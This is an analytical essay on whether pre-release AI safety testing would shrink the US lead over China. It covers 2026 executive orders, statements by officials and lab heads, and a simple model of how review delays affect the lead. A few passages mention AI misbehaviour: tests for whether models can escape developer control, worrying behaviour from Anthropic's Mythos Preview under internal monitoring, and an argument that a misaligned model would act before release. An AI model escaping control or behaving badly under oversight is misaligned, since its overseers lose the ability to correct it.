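# Do Weeks of AI Safety Testing Change the US Lead over China?

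## The claim that testing delay helps China, and the terms it depends on

Pre-release testing of artificial intelligence means checking a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Testers check, for example, whether the model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control. In the United States, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable at a given date) do much of this testing themselves. By agreement, they let outsiders do some of it, including the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, some politicians, campaigners and company heads called for making such tests compulsory. Opponents argue that Chinese companies will use the delay to catch up.

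President Trump raised that objection in May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary review before release, with a window of up to 90 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), reports that Trump said the country was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that morning that a voluntary system could turn into licensing. The order that Trump signed on June 2 has a shorter window of 30 days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*.

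### The argument taken apart

The strongest argument that testing delay helps China is that AI models improve so fast that weeks matter. A company that submits to review ships later than one that doesn't, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour review, concede that this is a real drawback. The delay may also compound, because companies now use each model to help build the next. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives this as the main reason why progress has sped up so sharply since the summer of 2026 (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If so, a week's delay today would set back every later model by a week, perhaps more. Meanwhile, Chinese developers don't have to submit to American review, and customers who don't want to wait can go to them.

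For the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. Testing postpones a model's release by as long as the test takes.
2. The Chinese rival does not lose the same amount of time.
3. The postponed time comes off the US lead.
4. The lead is small enough for the loss to matter.
5. The loss is worse than whatever the testing would have prevented.

These are separate claims, and a person can accept that testing causes delay without accepting the conclusion. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that it causes delay but think the cyber threat from frontier models justifies it, though they allow that reasonable people can disagree.

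A four-week test delays release by four weeks only if the company would otherwise have launched on the day the test began. Companies already spend time on their own checks and on preparing a launch, so an outside test that runs alongside this work adds only the time it continues after the work is done. The delay can also be longer than the test. Frazier and Rozenshtein wonder whether CAISI has the resources to handle a queue, and cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, adds that a phase in which only trusted partners have access might follow the thirty days.

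Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of evaluations costs around $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent training its Gemini model. Wilson concluded that testing is too cheap to slow innovation. This answers the objection that testing is too expensive, but the China argument is about how much time it takes.

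Chinese developers may also face delay. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that before offering a model to the public in China, developers must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it passes the state's content controls. Those controls have little to do with bioweapons or hacking, but developers still have to go through them. The same article proposes requiring Chinese models to pass American safety tests before they enter the US market. That would put Chinese and American developers on equal terms only within the United States.

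It would also be awkward to enforce because Chinese companies often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and put the weights online on July 27. After that, users could run it without further permission from Moonshot. The leading American models are mostly closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's own service. A developer can grant access to a closed model in stages and later revoke it, but can't take back open weights, so a check before release matters more for open-weight models.

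Delay might slow both countries in one more way. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have less worth stealing and weaker models whose outputs they could train their own models on (a practice called distillation). Delaying only the release would have part of this effect. Chinese companies would wait longer to query the new model as customers, but a thief inside the developer's network could still take it before launch.

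### Where a test can fall

A frontier model goes through roughly four stages. Engineers train it, company staff start using it internally, selected partners get access, and then the public does. The stages overlap, and a company may stop before public release.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, in stages. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's internal systems, according to the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks). Anthropic then gave the model only to a small number of partners, for use in cyber defence. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, dates that launch to April 7, six weeks after staff began using the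 early version. Anthropic released a later model in separate versions for the public and for trusted partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and the partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

Most of the political argument concerns tests just before public release. Some outside testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model at that stage, when they used to get weeks. But a number of people in the field think this is the wrong stage to focus on. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in the same article that a capable model with bad aims will do its harm before release, during training or internal tests.

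The companies' own experience partly supports this. Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour review, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks also exposed kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access as a result.

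Advocates of testing therefore face a tradeoff. The safety case for testing early is good, but early tests are the most likely to delay a company's own research. Testing just before public release interferes with research far less, but by then staff have been using the model for weeks.

### Delaying a release and delaying development

A release delay postpones the public's access to a finished model while the developer continues its own work. A development delay slows the training of a model or its use in building the next one.

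Anthropic has had both kinds of delay. In the six weeks between February 24 and April 7, its staff could use Mythos Preview and outsiders could not. Any part of that time spent waiting rather than finishing the model was a release delay. In November 2026, the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is a development delay, which does not in itself prevent the company from selling the model to customers in the meantime.

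The programmer Jeremy Howard took this separation to its extreme in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in June. Howard wrote that if the aim is to slow down self-improving AI, the leading lab should stop using its best model for frontier research and everyone else should have access to it. He does not want such a slowdown. His point was that Anthropic had chosen the reverse, keeping its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others' use of it for the same purpose.

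The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modelled two of Anthropic's measures: a 14-day wait before researchers can use a new model, and a single six-week postponement of a large training run. The 14-day wait slowed progress more, assuming the company kept to it for every new model as AI took over more of the research. Researchers can continue their other work while a training run is postponed, but each waiting period keeps them from using their best model.

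So the third premise, that a delay is subtracted from the lead, is fairly natural for a development delay. For a release delay, it also requires that later sales slow research. They could do so by reducing revenue, since a company that sells later has less to spend on chips and staff, and investors may become less willing to fund it. But Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that while computing power is scarce, serving customers and developing models compete for it directly. On that view, delaying a model's release leaves more chips free for research. Determining which effect is larger would require data.

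The two kinds of delay often appear in the same bill, which makes them easy to confuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing as well as speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. A sound objection to the speed limits may have little bearing on the tests.

### What a lead in months measures

A lead in months is the time between a US model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

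In a hypothetical case, an American lab reaches one level in January and a higher one in October, when a Chinese lab reaches the lower level. The backward-looking gap is nine months. If the Chinese lab then needs a year to reach the higher level, the forward-looking gap is twelve months. The forward-looking gap is larger because the Chinese lab takes longer than the American lab did to get from the lower level to the higher one. The gaps would be equal if both labs took the same time, and the forward-looking gap would be smaller if the Chinese lab found a shortcut.

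Published figures are usually backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure is a forecast that rests on guesses about chips, talent and much else. Measuring the backward-looking gap still takes some judgement. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's performance usually falls between those of two American models, and the gap is longer if dated from the weaker of the two. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and compare the lines. The gap also depends on which tests are used. The 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 included none on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, so a gap that had closed on those 35 might still be open in the fields that worry governments most.

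The measured gap also depends on which date is used for each model, and safety testing can change that date. Outsiders seldom know when a company finished a model, so they use the release date. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 could have used February 24 or April 7, and chose the later date because nobody outside the companies knows the internal dates of the other models. If an American company holds back a finished model for four weeks, a gap computed from release dates shrinks by four weeks, even if neither country has gained ground in development. scaling01 lists the more thorough safety testing at US labs among the reasons why published gaps understate the American lead.

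### Lead in what?

The number of months by which US models are ahead is only one measure of the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long, and complains that talk of a race draws attention away from manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. In arguments about testing, "lead" tends to mean one of three things.

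The US lead can mean an advantage in the ability of the best model. Delaying a release doesn't change the ability of the best model inside the lab, but it does affect which model is the best available to the public.

The US lead can mean a lead in computing power, the stock of advanced chips that a country's companies can use to train and run models. scaling01 argues that two countries with equally good models would still be unequal in a war or an all-out race if one had a million of the latest chips and the other had only older ones, because the chips determine how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast. A few weeks of testing do not change who owns the chips.

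It can also mean use across the economy, which a release delay affects most directly. Businesses that build products on a frontier model have to wait for it, and some may turn to an open-weight Chinese model they can already download. Wilson argues the opposite, that people who don't trust AI won't use it and that testing would lead more of them to do so. Both could be true, with the delay reducing use over weeks and testing increasing it over years.

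None of these quite covers military advantage. Wilson observes that testing a model before public release need not keep it from the government, which can get access earlier through private agreements with the developer, as security agencies often have with other technologies.

### How large a loss would count

Whether a delay makes a material difference depends on the measure used, and people in this debate rarely name theirs. One possible measure is the share of the lead that is lost. This is easy to compute but also easy to abuse, because the same three weeks are a large share of a short lead and a small share of a long one, so the result depends heavily on whose estimate of the lead is used. Another is whether the delay changes which country leads. By that standard, a delay could use up most of the lead and still not count, while a single week would count if the two countries were nearly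 tied.

Whether the US lead is long enough also depends on what it is for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the China objection as partly that the US advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the most dangerous systems safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is nowhere near that long. Both can be right, because a lead can be ample for some weeks of testing and far too short for the slowdown Lifland wants.

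A third measure is lasting loss, either of customers who leave during the wait and don't come back or of a security advantage. This is closest to what opponents of testing say they fear, but it is the hardest to observe, because a customer who left in June may return in August. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the June order as an attempt to give defenders early use of powerful hacking tools while keeping those tools from adversaries for a time. If defenders repair their systems in those thirty days, the delay will have improved American security.

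## What officials and companies have said testing would cost

Long before the White House drafted a review of AI models, American politicians and companies were warning that regulation would help China. Most explained how, usually by saying that rules take up time and money that Chinese rivals don't have to spend, but very few gave a number.

### Statements before 2026

Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes them alongside many later statements about AI. The warning was about antitrust law, not testing, but it relied on the same argument that restricting US companies helps their Chinese competitors.

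In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and test for catastrophic risks. In a letter to the bill's author, the company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that federal rules should protect the country's edge in AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. But engineers who leave California mostly go elsewhere in America, so the risk of losing them was a better argument for federal law than for the claim that testing would shrink the US lead over China.

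The companies relied more heavily on arguments about China in early 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI said that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that state laws could burden developers with compliance work and weaken national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic, which now campaigns for testing, asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though much of its concern was electricity. It also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. All three companies sell AI models and would have to do the compliance work. In the passages that Abiri quotes, none of them estimates how many weeks of delay a law would cause.

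In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security. The complaint in both cases was largely that companies would have to follow different laws in different states. A single federal test would not create that problem, so the 2025 debate offers little evidence about how much such a test would reduce the US lead.

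### The draft with a 90-day review

After Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do to computer networks, officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order on federal testing. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for medicines, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, criticised the idea on social media. The resulting draft made testing voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

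Trump called off the signing on May 21, citing the lead over China. Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had spoken to him between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Zuckerberg's Meta and Musk's xAI both develop advanced models that the government might have wanted to review. Musk has denied pressing the administration to shelve the order, PYMNTS reported. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which is critical of Sacks, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive holdings in AI and cryptocurrency.

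The companies on the other side had interests too. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to share models with CAISI, so a formal scheme would have changed less for them than for a company new to testing.

Besides his warning about licensing, Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government and that a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico for this account, which includes no estimate of how long a review would delay a model or how much ground China would gain, and Trump gave no estimate either.

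It's also unclear how far China decided the matter. One person familiar with the events told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Politico reported that some chief executives couldn't make it to the ceremony and planned to send deputies. An industry source raised a more practical worry with Axios, that a company that had given its model to the American government for up to 90 days might not be free to share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models, and if it had to wait its turn, two reviews that now overlap would run one after the other. The American review would then cause a delay longer than its stated length. Few other critics gave such a concrete account of how testing could slow companies down.

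Testing was voluntary in the draft order Trump declined to sign, at least in the leaked text that Gizmodo published. Developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days, and a separate clause rules out using the section to create any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, however, described the 90 days of testing as mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. That push may well have happened in the negotiations, but the leaked draft was already voluntary.

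A disclaimer doesn't fully address fears of de facto licensing, since officials can pressure companies without any formal power to refuse a launch. The White House had reportedly already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies without such an order in place. This shows that informal control is a real possibility and that cancelling the order would not have removed it.

It is less clear how long a review the companies wanted. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that they had pushed for 14 days, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) attributes the same figure to CNN. A later CNN story, carried by the TV station KVIA, says only that many companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) cites the New York Times for an earlier version in which companies could share models 14 to 90 days before release, which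 would make 14 days the bottom of the government's own range. If the companies did ask for 14 days, they evidently found two weeks tolerable, but they don't seem to have explained in public why twelve weeks was too long.

### The order of June 2

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the proposal despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. Most of it concerns the government's own defences: hardening federal networks, hiring security staff, and setting up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. One section covers the review of AI models. It is almost the same as in the leaked draft, but the period fell from 90 days to 30.

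The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access to it. The section does not let the government stop a launch.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, get the model before everyone else so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. Many news reports, such as the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), said instead that the 30 days come before public release. The order sets no length for the partner phase, so a developer could take the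 full 30 days and still be some way from a public launch. The first people to wait are the defenders the scheme is meant to help. For a model like Mythos, which went only to partners, they may be the only people outside government who wait.

Sacks welcomed the change in a post reproduced in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), writing that the shorter period lets American labs comply "without delaying new model releases". This is a large concession from the best-known advocate of the China argument, because it means a month of review need not delay a release. He may be right if the review runs alongside a month or so of launch preparation. But he gave no figures for how long launches take, and his claim fits poorly with an order that puts the 30 days before the partner phase.

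He also wrote that the order should apply only to a model with a real jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to small updates such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. If officials follow that reading, few models will face review, and a long queue is unlikely. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check how many models it covers.

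The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. The framework that followed in August covers only closed models. It therefore doesn't delay American companies that publish their models' weights, and these companies compete most directly with China's open-weight developers. The choice is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can take back open weights.

### Six to nine months

On June 8, 2026, six days after the order, Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. Opposing that while welcoming the 30-day review is consistent if he expects an FDA-style process to take much longer, but he didn't say how long.

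Sacks's earlier estimates were lower. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he put the lead at three to six months, Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported. Alper reported for Reuters that he repeated that figure in June 2025 and again warned against too much regulation. By his estimates, then, the lead grew over the following year, while OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share their models with the government's testers.

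Sacks's estimate of the lead went up, so his figures don't show that testing reduced it. They don't prove that testing is harmless either, because restrictions on chip sales or heavier American investment could have widened the lead by more than testing narrowed it. Sacks has not published a method, so the change may reflect only his impression at the time. His policy advice stayed the same while his estimate rose, which suggests that he didn't base the advice on the size of the lead.

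In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, Sacks also predicts that Chinese and other models will have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and concludes that what American labs do is not the real issue. He is right that an American test can't stop China from getting these abilities. But if they are coming that soon, it becomes more useful for defenders to have a few weeks alone with the American model, so his forecast supports a short review at least as well as it supports no review.

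On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Sacks noted that the model had taken first place on a leaderboard for coding websites and was at or near the frontier on other tests. He complained that the United States was hampering itself with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of model releases. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports the post and also describes Anthropic's competing proposal from five weeks earlier, which would let the government block a frontier model that failed independent safety tests.

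Kimi K3 is good evidence that the lead is small in some kinds of work. It is weak evidence about the effect of testing, because Moonshot caught up on those tests when the US had no compulsory review. The approval process that Sacks was attacking didn't exist. Congress had not passed Anthropic's proposal, and the agencies had not finished the voluntary framework.

### Queues, and who should slow down

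In August Sacks wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. He said models would queue for testing and approval, while China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports this as part of a wider quarrel in which Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he meant frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that his company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and spare smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending.

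Both men have money at stake, since Anthropic would probably find compliance easier than a new competitor would, and Sacks invests in AI companies. But Amodei's reply answers part of the charge, because a rule that applies only at the frontier is a poor way to keep small companies out. It doesn't answer the point about China, whose developers would still gain if only the leading American companies had to wait.

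The claim that a queue would cause delays can be tested, because the wait depends on how many models arrive, how long each review takes and how many the testers can handle at once. Sacks gave none of these figures. A fixed deadline after which a company may launch regardless would cap the wait, but it would let some models through unexamined.

Kahn answers that San Francisco's sandwich shops face plenty of regulation and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a fair reply to the claim that rules destroy competition, but it is weak on China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with unregulated ones there. Kahn more persuasively points out that China's rules on data labelling and on marking AI-generated content are stricter than America's. Kahn also suggests that the United States could exempt models built for national security, but doubts that this would be wise.

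The argument moved from testing to the pace of development in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Musk, who was reportedly among those who spoke to Trump before the May cancellation, also backed him. Sacks responded that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. The headline of Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, refers to this response.

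Sacks is right about the law, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals as well as to Chinese ones. A law could at least remove the risk of falling behind American rivals. A voluntary slowdown by every leading American lab would also give China as many extra months as a compulsory one, so his reply makes more sense as an objection to government power than to delay. He has also made that objection openly, writing in August that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

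Supporters of testing have done little better at estimating its cost. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a poll the day after Trump cancelled the May signing. It found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for models to be tested and approved. The poll and the letter show that people on Trump's own side don't all oppose testing, but they aren't evidence about whether a month of testing would help China.

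### Abiri's reply

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has written the most systematic answer to the China argument. It argues against the doctrine, which Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The doctrine is sound only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows development enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than rushing takes away. Abiri thinks all three conditions fail.

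The main evidence on how long the American lead might last is that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Abiri takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index and attributes the change to cheaper computing, openly published models, and researchers who take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

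The percentages are less informative than they look because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Chinese model had 1,400 points, a lead of 1.7 per cent would be about 24 points, and the usual formula would predict that users prefer the American model about 53 times in 100. A lead of 9.3 per cent would be 130 points, and the prediction would rise to about 68 times in 100. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink both percentages without changing those predictions. Users did come to see less difference between the models, but neither percentage can be converted into months, and votes on which answer reads better reveal little about the models' abilities in hacking or biology.

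Abiri's other figures come from two tests on which the best models were close to full marks by the end of 2024, so the leader had little room to extend its lead. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. All these measurements also stop in early 2025.

Even if the gap did close that fast, people could still disagree about whether the lead was worth protecting. Abiri reasons that an advantage that disappears within months is not worth a permanent loss of safety, while Sacks looks at a lead of similar length and concludes that every month counts. They disagree about what a temporary lead is good for. If a country can use six months in the lead to secure its networks or win customers who stay, losing one of those months does lasting harm, but if rivals catch up half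 a year later and nothing has changed in between, the loss hardly matters. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, so the claim that leads are short-lived can't settle the question without the claim about security.

The argument that regulation would not slow AI development relies mostly on evidence from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. But that shows only that the sandbox is faster than the regulator's standard procedure, and American AI developers currently need no federal licence. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, and presents it as early evidence from AI regulation, although the survey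 was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. IBM reported that common standards cut data clearance times by about 60 per cent. That finding does concern AI, but not the testing of finished models. Abiri concedes that bad regulation can cause harm, citing American banking rules that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year.

China provides the closest comparison, and its experience offers evidence for both sides. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its Ernie Bot chatbot for roughly six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment. This shows that Chinese developers face delays too, but also that compulsory review before release can take far longer than a few weeks, as opponents of American testing fear. Most of the leading Chinese models that followed cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Beijing had also dropped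 a general licensing requirement from its draft rules before they took effect, so Sacks has some basis for thinking that China will avoid constraints that slow its companies down too much.

Abiri's final objection is that racing without safeguards gives rivals the same dangerous abilities a few months later and leaves everyone more exposed, first to cyberattacks and misinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. This is a serious reply to anyone who wants no oversight, but it fits the 2026 dispute less well, because Sacks accepted a 30-day review and says he favours targeted measures against particular risks. Choosing between his position and Anthropic's depends on how much danger a few more weeks of testing, or a power to block a launch, would remove. Abiri discusses oversight in general and doesn't estimate that.

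## Calculating how a delay changes a lead

Neither side in the Washington dispute calculated how much of the American lead a month of testing would use up. The simple calculation below illustrates how to do this, adding one assumption at a time. Several of its values are guesses, but it shows which guesses the answer depends on.

The visible lead is the lead an outsider would calculate from release dates. If a review delays an American model's release by *d* days and its Chinese rival's release date doesn't change, the visible lead falls by *d* days.

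How much a delay matters depends on the length of the lead, which benchmark comparisons have estimated at about four months and about seven. If the lead is seven months, or 213 days, a 30-day review takes up 14 per cent of it, and the 90-day review in Trump's abandoned draft would take up 42 per cent. If it is four months, or 122 days, the same reviews take up 25 and 74 per cent. If the lead is only three weeks, a 30-day review eliminates it, and the Chinese model comes out nine days before the American one.

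These figures assume that the company would otherwise have launched on the day the review began, and that Chinese developers gain nothing from American releases. Both assumptions probably overstate how much testing reduces the US lead.

### Launch preparation and the rival's own wait

Suppose the company needs *p* days to prepare the launch anyway and runs the *d*-day review at the same time. The review then delays the launch by *d* − *p* days, or not at all if *d* is less than *p*. With 20 days of preparation, a 30-day review delays the launch by 10 days, or 5 per cent of a seven-month lead. A 90-day review still delays it by 70 days, or 33 per cent of the lead, because the overlap removes only 20 days.

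Sacks's statement that American labs could comply with a 30-day review without delaying releases implies that *p* is at least 30. Arvind Krishna, who runs IBM, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). If *p* is 20, most reviews in that range would not delay a release. But the overlap prevents delay only if the company releases the same version that was tested. If the testers find a serious fault and the company retrains the model, they have to repeat some of the review.

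A US delay may also slow the Chinese rival if it trains on the outputs of American models. If a share *s* of its progress depends on the US release, a delay of *d* days shortens the lead by (1 − *s*)*d* days. At *s* = 0.5, a 30-day review shortens the lead by 15 days and a 90-day review by 45. At *s* = 1, both releases are delayed equally and the lead doesn't change. The true value of *s* probably depends on the length of the delay, since a company with a stock of outputs from the previous American model can keep training on them for a few weeks but perhaps not for three months.

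Chinese developers face delays too, but most of these don't offset a new American one. They already have to pass a state assessment before release. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, they also have less computing power, because of American export controls and weaker domestic chips, and far less access to capital. These constraints have already pushed back the Chinese release dates that people use to calculate a lead of four or seven months, so subtracting them from the lead lost to an American review would count them twice. Only a new Chinese delay, such as a longer assessment, would reduce that loss.

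### One delay and a series of delays

Release delays don't add up across models. If every American model spends an extra 30 days in review, the fifth reaches the public 30 days late, just as the first did, because its developer kept working during the reviews. Anyone who multiplies 30 days by the number of models released each year is treating each release delay as a full development delay.

The loss accumulates only if a late release also makes the next model late. If a fraction *f* of each *d*-day review delay carries over, a company that releases *n* models a year loses *n* × *f* × *d* days of development every year, on top of the one-off loss. With four models a year, *f* = 0.25 and a 30-day review, that comes to 30 days a year. The fifth model would be 60 days late, with 30 days from its own review and 30 carried over from the previous four.

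If nothing else changed, the carried-over part of the delay would use up a seven-month lead in about seven years and a four-month lead in about four. With 90-day reviews, the seven-month lead would be gone in under two and a half years and the four-month lead in about sixteen months.

| Assumption, changed one at a time | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Review adds its full length | 30 days (14% of seven months, 25% of four) | 90 days (42%, 74%) |
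| 20 days overlap with launch preparation | 10 days (5%, 8%) | 70 days (33%, 57%) |
| Half of Chinese progress waits for the US release | 15 days (7%, 12%) | 45 days (21%, 37%) |
| Four models a year, a quarter of each delay carries over | 30 days once, then 30 more each year | 90 days once, then 90 more each year |

With all the assumptions together, a 30-day review costs five days once and another five each year.

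Four models a year is a reasonable figure for one company. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that developers worldwide would produce 14 to 16 models a year using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. If four companies account for most of those models, each produces about four a year.

The worldwide total matters more for the queue that Sacks warned about. If 15 models a year each need 30 days of review, one or two are under review on an average day. If each needs 90 days, the average is nearly four. A testing body that could handle only two at a time would finish about eight 90-day reviews a year, and the queue would grow until somebody began approving models without a full review. Forbes reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That number is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many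 long reviews CAISI could run at once.

### How a release could feed the next model

The size of *f* determines whether testing sets the United States back by a fixed or growing number of days, and *f* is the hardest of these values to estimate.

A delay most obviously affects a lead through money. A company that launches late keeps selling its old model, so it loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought in. Outside funding may also come later. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will put in some money, then wait to see what the resulting products earn before deciding on more, and a later launch makes them wait longer for that evidence.

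*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a way to convert lost money into lost time. The paper measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The paper assumes that compute drives progress both through training and through the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

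By that rule, if a company loses 30 days of progress a year to four 30-day delays (*f* = 0.25), its compute growth must have been cut by about 8 per cent. Compute that would have grown fourfold in a year would have to grow about 3.6-fold instead. This seems a lot to lose from four late launches when the older models stay on sale. However, the paper concedes that its assumption about algorithms is contestable, and that assumption rules out a runaway improvement in software on a fixed stock of chips.

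Customers also supply data, and a company whose new model is under review still gets data from the users of its old ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how an AI company might report its use of chips. Research on new capabilities takes 64 per cent, serving customers takes 19 per cent, and customer work that the company also trains on takes 2 per cent. Even a small share of the chips could yield valuable data.

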